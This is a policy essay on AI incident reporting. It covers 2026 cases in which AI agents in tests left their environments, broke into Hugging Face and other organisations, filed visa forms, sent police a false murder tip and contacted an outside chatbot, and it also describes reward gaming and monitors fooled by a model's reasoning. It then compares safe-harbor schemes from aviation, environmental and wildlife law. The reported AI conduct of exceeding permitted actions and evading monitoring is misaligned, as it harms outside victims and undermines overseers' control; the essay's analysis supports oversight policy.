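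On 16 October the federal standards institute NIST, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Their document defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that such an event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies' document defines near misses separately and encourages developers to share those too.

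Under these practices, developers should monitor agents' reasoning, outputs and network traffic, test whether the monitors work, and keep logs that nobody can alter, according to a summary in the National Law Review. When they find an incident, they should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, rebuild the affected systems, and restart only after checking that the new controls would have caught the incident. A developer that follows this advice pays for monitoring, then pays much more each time it finds an incident. Ignoring the advice breaks no law, but the practices are likely to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, according to the summary.

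OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The requirement would also apply to OpenAI's rivals in California, so a company that looked carefully for incidents would no longer be at a disadvantage to one that didn't. The definition is fairly narrow, however, and wouldn't cover an agent that submitted false information to a government website.

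### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside California's law

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and the agents had left the test environment. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages over five days, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

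California officials said that this did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, repeats their statement in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, citing Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

The wording of the law explains the officials' conclusion. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The harm required ranges from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and did relatively little financial damage.

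The fourth kind requires no injury, but it must meet three conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. It must also have happened in a way that demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena weren't sure the first condition was met, because the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The second was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skills, not whether its agents would attack a real company. The third was the hardest to satisfy. An agent that can hack without human help is more dangerous than one that can't, but almost any improvement in a model's abilities adds to its potential for harm, and this breach was far from a mass-casualty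 event.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so they have the same gap. Arnold and Llerena objected that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets such conditions until somebody investigates it, but a report is supposed to start that investigation. The conditions also give developers a reason to investigate less. If OpenAI had never examined whether its agents concealed their actions, it would have had no finding of deception to report.

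OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to GovAI. But European law doesn't require an independent investigation of such an incident, or require developers to share what they learn from it with the rest of the industry.

### Who found the incidents

By November it was clear that AI companies had often disclosed incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, as CNA reported. The main cases differ considerably in who discovered the incident and how long that took.

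| Incident | Who found it | Time taken | What followed for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its own agents | Hugging Face disclosed it within days; OpenAI took five days more | Pause in some training; Senate inquiry |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic | About three months to find the earliest; six days to publish | Pauses in hacking tests and some training |
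| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | Anthropic, while gathering records for outside investigators | About seven months to find; disclosed in September | Search of 481 million transcripts |
| Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute take unauthorised actions online, 25–28 July | The institute | About a week to publish | Anthropic begins its own analysis |
| OpenAI agents misbehave on US government websites | OpenAI; Transluce recorded a further case | Weeks or months | Pause in training, by one account |
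| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training, 20 September | OpenAI | Days | Training run stopped; wider pause |
| Claude models file 20 visa forms on a live government site, August 2025 and May 2026 | Anthropic | Up to about 13 months to find; disclosed in October | White House warning; less internet access in tests |
| Claude model sends police a false murder tip, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days to find; nine days to tell the police | Test stopped; public criticism |

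Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public learned from OpenAI whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, that its own agents were probably responsible. Outside discovery therefore requires both noticing the damage and connecting it to a developer. In the earlier model, q is the chance that both happen, which may be much lower than the chance that a victim notices a break-in. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to identify the company behind an agent.

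In one of the Anthropic cases, a Claude model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic discovered the wider break-in only when it read its own records.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found misbehaviour much faster. It had deliberately given agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Some invented identities to try to persuade the volunteer in charge of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the last run.

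The institute was in a good position to look. It wanted to know how the models behaved, and it had only 122 runs to examine. Because it didn't sell either model, it had less to lose from a bad result than the companies did. But it was reporting on its own tests, and it could have received some of the blame for letting the agents onto the internet.

Researchers not involved in the tests also found cases. An independent laboratory found that as early as March, agents doing ordinary data-gathering tasks had probed public data services for weaknesses when normal methods failed, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI behaviour, recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents presumed to be linked to OpenAI, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. OpenAI had said that its agents interacted in unintended ways with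 the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Outsiders could find such cases because the agents left traces on websites that other people run.

### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic's reviews are the most detailed account of what a developer finds when it checks its past test runs. It began the first review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It searched 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious one, a model gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data.

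The models were supposed to work in sealed simulations, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests left the simulations connected to the internet. Anthropic notified the testing company and the three victims on 27 July. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

These incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which helps to explain why nobody had found them sooner. Anthropic later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. For a 95 per cent chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 55,000 runs, or 39 per cent of the total.

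But the size of the logs is only a partial excuse, because Anthropic found the incidents within about a day of deciding to search all the runs. It could presumably have run a similar search in May or June. Anthropic acknowledged that it and the testing company could both have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also said that a test with only fictional targets may seem to carry little risk, which is a plausible innocent reason for monitoring such tests lightly.

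In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed a set of runs that the quick search had missed. They included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had therefore found at most three-quarters of the serious incidents, and Anthropic discovered the gap because it had arranged to show the records to outsiders.

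Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four again is modest evidence that the wider search worked. A search with a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident independently would catch all four about 6 per cent of the time. But Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, and an unfamiliar kind could be harder to find. A developer can make a serious effort to look and still miss an incident. In a separate test, monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning repeatedly stated that the model was in a simulation,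 and the monitors treated this as true.

Anthropic next looked for less serious cases, and on 9 October it disclosed several kinds. In one, a model couldn't open the practice government form it was meant to complete, so it found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. A State Department official said that Anthropic's models had submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

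Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website to submit an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The site's spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly forbidden it to submit forms.

The Philadelphia case shows how little a reporting deadline can achieve by itself. The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. That would have met SB 53's 15-day deadline with six days to spare, had the law covered the incident. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic took eight times as long to detect the tip as to notify the police, and no reporting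 deadline in California, New York or the European code would have shortened the time to detection.

Anthropic also changed its mind about how to classify the incidents. In July it described the first three as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developer intends, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after experiments suggested that the models had dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real. When researchers edited the record of the Claude Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous.

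Anthropic's first classification, which blamed a badly configured test rather than a reckless model, was the more convenient one for a company that sells the models, because a test is easier to fix. An incentive could distort this kind of judgement, although Anthropic attributed the error to its wish to publish quickly. It then did the research that overturned that account, and published the result.

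### What followed disclosure

None of these disclosures triggered a legal obligation to pause, but developers still adopted some costly safeguards. Anthropic briefly stopped its own hacking tests, and it suspended those that outside organisations ran on its unreleased models. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

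OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In a further incident on 20 September, an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to the episodes on government websites.

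Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company evidently did so because, in internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Official investigations can give developers another reason to avoid disclosing incidents. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Late that month an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure can't have caused it. The commission could still use what developers publish about their incidents. Merken and Scarcella explain that it can act against a company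 that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

A candid report also creates wider legal risks. It may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor, as Hoefer notes. The three agencies' October practices call for such evidence and reports but do not address whether a company could keep them confidential in court.

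The closest example of a trigger in operation came in June, before any of these disclosures. The US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access to both models (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The government cited national security. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

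Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and a jailbreak isn't an incident until somebody uses it to cause harm. But the order showed every developer that news of a modest flaw could take its best products off the market. Developers would have had good reason to worry about who else might test their models and what those testers might report.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had just set up to oversee advanced AI, responded to the October disclosures by saying that developers must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a recurrence. It called this process "not optional" but, as PJ Media observed, didn't specify a penalty for failing to comply. The task force's leaders later warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility,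 according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system for developers to report incidents. According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. In November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, and the task force discussed relief from legal consequences for critical infrastructure operators that report cyberattacks.

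Like a penalty for concealment alone, the demand for immediate disclosure puts no pressure on a developer that hasn't searched. Anthropic received the warning because it searched old records for minor misbehaviour that had mostly gone unnoticed. A rival that had never searched would have had nothing to disclose and would have escaped the criticism. The task force may have had good reason to be angry, since an AI model had been filing false applications with the government, but other companies could easily conclude that they are better off not searching their old logs.

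### How well the incentive explains the record

Several facts fit the theory that developers gain by not finding incidents. A victim discovered the most serious incident. Anthropic searched its records only after a rival's disclosure, when the oldest break-in was already six months old. Both companies learned of some incidents long after they happened, and outside researchers found others. Michael's reporting system and the October practices came after the incidents, so for most of the year developers had little official guidance on what to look for.

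Anthropic's next actions don't fit a simple version of the theory, in which a company avoids any finding that could cost it money. It reported break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed and that no American law clearly required it to report. It then searched more than 3,000 times as many transcripts, and later published minor cases that embarrassed it. OpenAI paused training after incidents that it had detected itself, and asked California to make monitoring compulsory.

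Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic was already looking for problems and accepting delays because of what it found, although these earlier problems were faults in training and not incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on an unreleased model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for problems and reinstated those only once its staff had fixed them.

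A more careful version of the theory can explain some of this. After the Hugging Face breach, developers had reason to think that victims, journalists and researchers would be watching for similar cases. In the earlier model, companies have more reason to look for incidents and report them when outsiders are more likely to discover them. A company can also gain credit for reporting first, and Anthropic's July post emphasized that it had found its incidents through a proactive review. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can sue if they later learn that a company concealed something important.

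The 2026 cases are also weaker evidence about mandatory safeguards than they might seem. A developer that reported an incident could choose its own response, including keeping a pause short or limiting it to the riskiest work. Companies that disclosed voluntarily in 2026 might behave differently if each disclosure brought them closer to a compulsory halt. The June order came closest to that situation, and Anthropic strongly objected to it.

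Late disclosure has explanations that don't involve incentives. The relevant records were enormous, and some came from tests that another company had built. Developers also had to work out what had happened, trace the affected organisations and decide what to tell them. Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations from its October report, partly because some had asked it to. Unclear duties may also have contributed, since a company that finds a batch of incomplete web forms in its logs might reasonably be unsure whether it needs to tell anyone.

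People can also discount a warning simply because they are in a hurry. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company says it was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish this kind of haste from a decision not to count a problem because fixing it would slow the work.

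Comparisons of developers based on these cases should also account for how the cases became known. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that disclosure and detection determine which incidents they can study. Anthropic appears most often in the list above, which may mean that its models misbehaved more, that it searched harder or that it disclosed more of what it found. Blood clot figures from the hospitals that scanned the most patients were hard to interpret for the same reason.

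An expert on AI systems told Reuters he suspected that other incidents at leading companies remained undetected or undisclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. This seems likely, since Anthropic found more incidents each time it widened its search, but his suspicion isn't evidence of why any such incidents remain undetected or undisclosed.

No source found so far shows a developer choosing not to look for incidents because finding them would have consequences. The closest case is Anthropic, which admitted that it reviewed only samples of its test transcripts, but nothing in its account suggests that it did so to avoid finding incidents. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a decision not to look leaves few records. Direct evidence would probably have to come from inside a company, for example from a manager's refusal to fund fuller monitoring because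 of what it might reveal.

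## Safe harbors for those who report

Penalties for concealing incidents give companies little reason to look for them. Regulators in other fields have instead tried safe harbors, which are rules that reduce or remove specified consequences for those who report under set conditions. Most waive fines, but very few ease the restrictions that may follow a report, even though a restriction could easily cost an AI developer more than any fine.

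### Immunity for near midair collisions

In 1968 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know how often aircraft nearly collided over the United States. Pilots had good reason not to report near collisions, because they might be admitting to flying at the wrong height or missing an instruction, and the FAA could suspend their licences for either. The agency therefore promised not to punish pilots or air traffic controllers over the near collisions they reported. It received more than 2,200 reports that year, several times the usual number, and judged about half of them hazardous.

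The FAA let the immunity end after 1971, and the number of reports fell sharply. In the early 1980s it counted only a few hundred near collisions a year. Better radar and traffic control may explain part of the decline, and by then some pilots were reporting to a separate NASA system. But near collisions are unlikely to have become several times as common in the same year that the FAA stopped punishing people for reporting them, so most of the jump in 1968 must have come from pilots who would otherwise have kept quiet.

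Two features of this scheme made it easy for immunity to work. A pilot who has narrowly missed another plane usually knows it, so the FAA only had to persuade people to report incidents, not to look for them. And once the FAA had waived the punishment, a report brought no restriction on the pilot's flying, so the only burden was a few minutes of paperwork.

### The terms of the EPA's Audit Policy

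The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a harder problem, because a company may not know it is breaking environmental law until it pays somebody to check. The EPA adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. Its terms are unusually detailed, so the policy is a good example of the choices involved in designing a safe harbor.

The first choice is which consequences to waive. An EPA fine normally has two parts. One recovers whatever the company saved by breaking the law, and the other, called the gravity-based penalty, reflects how serious the violation was. A company that meets every condition pays only the first part. If it meets every condition except finding the violation through an audit or a regular system for checking compliance, it also pays a quarter of the gravity-based penalty.

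Suppose a company saved $30,000 by not replacing a filter, and the gravity-based penalty would be $200,000. It would owe $230,000 if an inspector caught it. If it disclosed the problem itself, it would owe $80,000 if it had found the problem by chance and $30,000 if it had found it through an audit. The policy thus rewards companies for looking for problems as well as for reporting them, a distinction few safe harbors make. The reward for looking is $50,000 here.

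The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, though prosecutors can still charge individuals. The agency doesn't routinely ask for audit reports. The policy doesn't protect companies from lawsuits by neighbours or other private parties.

To qualify, a company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it. This period starts when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has or may have occurred. Under New York's RAISE Act, the reporting period starts when the company makes its own formal determination. A company has more control over when it makes that determination than over when an engineer first has good reason for suspicion.

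The company must disclose the violation before the government or a private plaintiff would have found it. It must normally correct the problem within 60 days, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, may have presented an imminent and substantial danger, or broke an existing order. It also excludes companies that had the same or a closely related violation at the same site within the previous three years.

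The EPA also gives no leniency for violations a company finds through monitoring the law already requires, such as readings from a compulsory smokestack sensor. This is reasonable when the monitor is hard to disable and the agency sees its readings. Copying the exclusion for AI would cause trouble if a state required developers to monitor their agents but couldn't check how well they did it, because a developer that monitored thoroughly and found a violation would get no leniency.

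### What companies disclosed

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the policy to disclose possible violations at more than 2,700 sites. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these violations with those the EPA had found through its own enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, mostly failures of reporting and record-keeping, such as not filing a form about stored chemicals. The EPA's own cases more often involved actual pollution.

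This may be because companies audited their paperwork but not their emissions, or because they found serious violations and fixed them quietly. The policy also excludes violations that did serious harm and those found through compulsory monitoring, which is how many emissions violations come to light. The figures can't separate these explanations, but they do show that a regulator shouldn't take a large number of disclosures as proof that companies are revealing their worst problems.

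*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reported more favourable results. Facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better with the law and improved their environmental performance. Regulators inspected these facilities less after they disclosed, and Toffel and Short concluded that the companies had deserved it. Fewer inspections would turn up fewer violations even if compliance had not changed, so the improvement in environmental performance is more persuasive. But companies chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to clean up. If so, the policy mostly identified companies that would have improved anyway.

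*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. A safe harbor is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be caught, so leniency seems to need inspections to be effective.

### Southwest Airlines and the planes that kept flying

The FAA also runs a Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program for airlines. An airline that finds it has broken a safety rule by mistake can tell the agency, stop the violation immediately and agree on a lasting fix. The FAA then closes the matter with a letter instead of a fine.

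In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights since the inspections were due. Under the program, Southwest should have grounded them until it had inspected them. It told the FAA that the violation had ended, but it kept flying the planes for about another week, making more than 1,400 flights. The FAA supervisor responsible for overseeing the airline's maintenance knew this and allowed it. When Southwest inspected the planes, it found cracks in several of them.

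Two FAA inspectors who had objected took the matter outside their office, and it became public in March 2008. They told a congressional committee that the supervisor had been too close to the airline, where a former FAA colleague of his managed regulatory compliance. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

The program's rules waived only the penalty. As a safeguard, the planes still had to stay on the ground until somebody had checked them. But the supervisor had the authority to accept the airline's word that the violation had stopped, and he used it to waive the safeguard too. Grounding 46 planes would have disrupted Southwest's schedule, and the disclosure let the airline avoid both the disruption and the fine.

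The Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that a second, more senior official review each disclosure before the FAA accepted or closed it, and that inspectors check that the airline had fixed the problem. Checking the fix would be harder for an AI regulator than for the FAA. An inspector can see whether a plane is in a hangar, but an outsider needs access to a developer's computers to confirm that the developer has stopped a training run or changed what its agents can reach.

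### Negligence, victims and trivial reports

The Southwest case supports a common objection to safe harbors, that they protect companies from the consequences of their carelessness. Legislators usually answer it by excluding the worst conduct. A US Senate bill introduced by Cynthia Lummis in June 2025 would shield AI developers from many lawsuits if they published how their systems work, but not if they acted recklessly or engaged in misconduct, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. The EPA excludes repeated violations and recovers what the company saved by breaking the law, so nobody profits from breaking it and then confessing.

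These exclusions give companies less reason to report serious incidents, which are the most likely to fall outside the safe harbor. A company often can't tell in advance whether a regulator will call its conduct reckless, so its lawyers may advise against reporting the incidents that the public most needs to hear about. Excluding intentional and repeated violations discourages reporting less than excluding all violations that caused serious harm, because a company has more control over whether it repeats a violation than over how much harm an accident does.

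A second objection is that if a safe harbor keeps reports out of court, people who have been hurt may lose their best evidence. The EPA and many states disagreed about this during the 1990s. Colorado, where Coors had faced fines over its own audit, was among the states that passed laws to keep environmental audits secret in legal proceedings. The EPA opposed these laws because it said they encouraged secrecy. Its own policy waived penalties but kept the evidence available.

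A middle course is to protect the investigators' analysis but let courts use the facts. American courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash in a suit for damages, but the parties can use the underlying factual evidence. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would apply a similar idea to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, it would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of the board's findings. If a court could still order the developer to hand over its logs, a victim who couldn't rely on those findings could still use the record of what the agents did. That depends on the developer having kept logs, so protecting the analysis makes most sense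 alongside a duty to preserve the data.

Some critics would rather increase liability than limit it. On 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties argued for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models that people misuse or that carry out attacks on their own. They reasoned that this would give companies a stronger incentive to prevent such attacks, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026). *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, opposes a separate Senate proposal to limit technology companies' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. Liability can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, so senators who want both prevention and candour would have to treat a developer that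 reports itself differently from one that doesn't.

The third objection is that leniency attracts trivial reports, as it apparently did under the Audit Policy. These needn't burden regulators much. Since 2015 the EPA has had an online system that handles routine paperwork violations almost automatically, which leaves its staff more time for the rest. A company may still confess to minor violations to build a reputation for honesty and attract fewer inspections. The best protection against that is to keep inspecting some of the companies that disclose. Some apparently trivial reports about AI could also be valuable. An agent's failed attempt to connect to an outside server does no harm, but several reports of such attempts from different companies might reveal a common fault.

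### Woodpeckers and a promise about future restrictions

The rules described so far waive penalties. American wildlife officials tried promising that good conduct wouldn't bring new restrictions, which is closer to what an AI developer would want.

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in living pines in the southeastern United States and prefers old ones, generally over 60 years. The Endangered Species Act prohibits landowners from harming the bird, and cutting down the trees it needs can count as harm. An owner who finds a colony may therefore have to leave a large area of valuable timber standing. The law doesn't stop anyone from cutting trees before a woodpecker arrives.

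*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether owners did this, using data on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. Owners were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, the closer their plots were to known woodpecker colonies. Owners near colonies might have differed from others in ways the data didn't capture. But Daowei Zhang reached a similar conclusion the next year with different data, and it is hard to think of another reason owners near woodpeckers in particular would give up the extra value of older timber.

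These landowners not only avoided looking for woodpeckers but also removed the conditions in which anyone could find one. A developer could do something similar by deleting its logs every week, which would be just as lawful if no rule required it to keep them.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service began offering safe harbor agreements in North Carolina in 1995, to protect the red-cockaded woodpecker, and adopted a national policy in 1999. Biologists first count the woodpeckers on the property, and that number becomes the baseline. The owner agrees to help the species, for instance by letting pines grow old and clearing the undergrowth. In return, the government promises not to impose further restrictions if more birds arrive. When the agreement ends, the owner may cut trees again, as long as enough habitat remains for the baseline number.

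For example, an owner who starts with two groups of woodpeckers and ends with five still has to protect only two. The agreement stops the owner's obligations from growing as a result of helping the birds, but it doesn't lift restrictions that already applied.

By the mid-2010s, more than 400 landowners had enrolled about 2.5 million acres for the woodpecker. In 2024 the government moved the bird from endangered to the less serious category of threatened. The agreements probably helped, but so did conservation on military bases and in national forests, where many of the birds live, and the nest boxes that biologists fitted into younger trees. Some of the owners who signed may never have intended to cut their pines. Still, enrolment shows that many people will accept a bird they once had reason to fear if it brings no new restrictions.

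A similar promise for AI developers would be harder to justify. The three extra groups of woodpeckers might not exist without the agreement, so the species loses little if the owner later cuts their trees. A fault in an AI system exists whether or not anybody looks for it, and a promise not to restrict the system would leave people exposed to it. The promise would do the least harm for old incidents, such as the break-ins that Anthropic found in its past test runs. A regulator could offer not to impose a pause over incidents in a developer's old records as long as the developer repaired any fault that remained and the model involved was no longer in use. A pause would then have little left to protect against, and developers would have less reason to leave those records unread.

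To set the baseline, landowners have to let biologists count the birds before signing, and those who suspect they have many may prefer not to take part. Developers with the worst logs would have the same reason to stay away.

### Proposals for AI developers

In a September 2026 GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. Kara also recommends requiring developers to report near misses, preserve specified data and plan how to fix failures, with officials checking that they make the changes. This resembles the EPA's policy, under which a company receives leniency but still has to make the repair. A pilot is a sensible way to start because nobody has tested whether AI developers respond to leniency, and a government can more easily withdraw a temporary rule if companies abuse it.

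California's SB 53 already provides modest protection by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use that law to obtain them. This limits the publicity a report brings, but the state can still act on what it learns.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at Governor Newsom's request, recommended a different kind of safe harbor, one that legally protects outside researchers who test AI models in good faith. These researchers can be sued or lose their accounts for breaking a company's terms of use. Protecting them makes outside discovery of incidents more likely, which gives the developer more reason to look for incidents itself, though reporting them remains just as burdensome. It would help most with problems that users can see, and hardly at all with those inside a company's own training runs.

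*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use deep access to non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. A regulator could make such an audit a condition of leniency, just as the EPA gives its full penalty reduction only to companies that search systematically for violations. Leniency would then depend on a search effort that someone outside the company had seen.

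The Lummis bill ties protection to the wrong kind of disclosure for encouraging developers to find and report incidents. Developers would be protected if they published how their models work, so that doctors, lawyers and other professionals could judge whether to use them. A developer could fully meet that condition without looking for incidents.

### The task force's 12 months of relief

Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, and he told developers whose products hack websites "you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. At a White House meeting on 12 November, the task force took a softer approach and urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents. News reports disagree about whom the task force meant to help.

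Bloomberg's account came from an unnamed official, and Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relayed it in Arabic. In this version, the purpose was to get AI companies to report serious security incidents. The official said that agencies' standards for acting against companies over cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The task force asked agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Bloomberg described this as a move away from the administration's earlier threats to punish companies that develop unsafe products.

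In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller describes a different beneficiary, companies that suffer a cyberattack because AI overwhelmed their defences. He reports that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against them, and he quotes a statement that the risks have changed for organisations which had reasonable protections "only a short time ago". A Reuters report carried by CNA also distinguished AI developers, who were the subject of the reporting standards in the administration's statement, from providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, for whom the statement said legal relief was under discussion.

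The relief was therefore probably meant mainly for companies that AI systems attack. Two of the three accounts describe it that way, and one of them quotes a statement whose wording fits a victim far better than the company whose agent did the damage. Bloomberg's version may still be partly right, since an AI company can also be a victim. Under Geller's description, Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, would have had a good claim to relief after the July break-in. Extending the relief to developers whose agents attack others would be a much broader policy, and hard to reconcile with what Clayton had said less than four weeks earlier.

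Either version has narrow legal effect, because the task force's advice to agencies doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, belongs to the task force and attended the meeting, so his agency may be receptive, though it was also investigating AI companies at the time. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) pointed out that the administration's statement didn't make clear whether reporting would be voluntary or which industries would have to do it.

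A fixed 12-month amnesty also does more to encourage companies to report incidents they already know about than to build systems for finding new ones. A company deciding whether to pay for better monitoring can't be sure that leniency will still be available when the monitoring starts to produce results. A company that finds an incident in the eleventh month has to decide quickly whether to report it before the relief ends.

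### A safe harbor that keeps expiring

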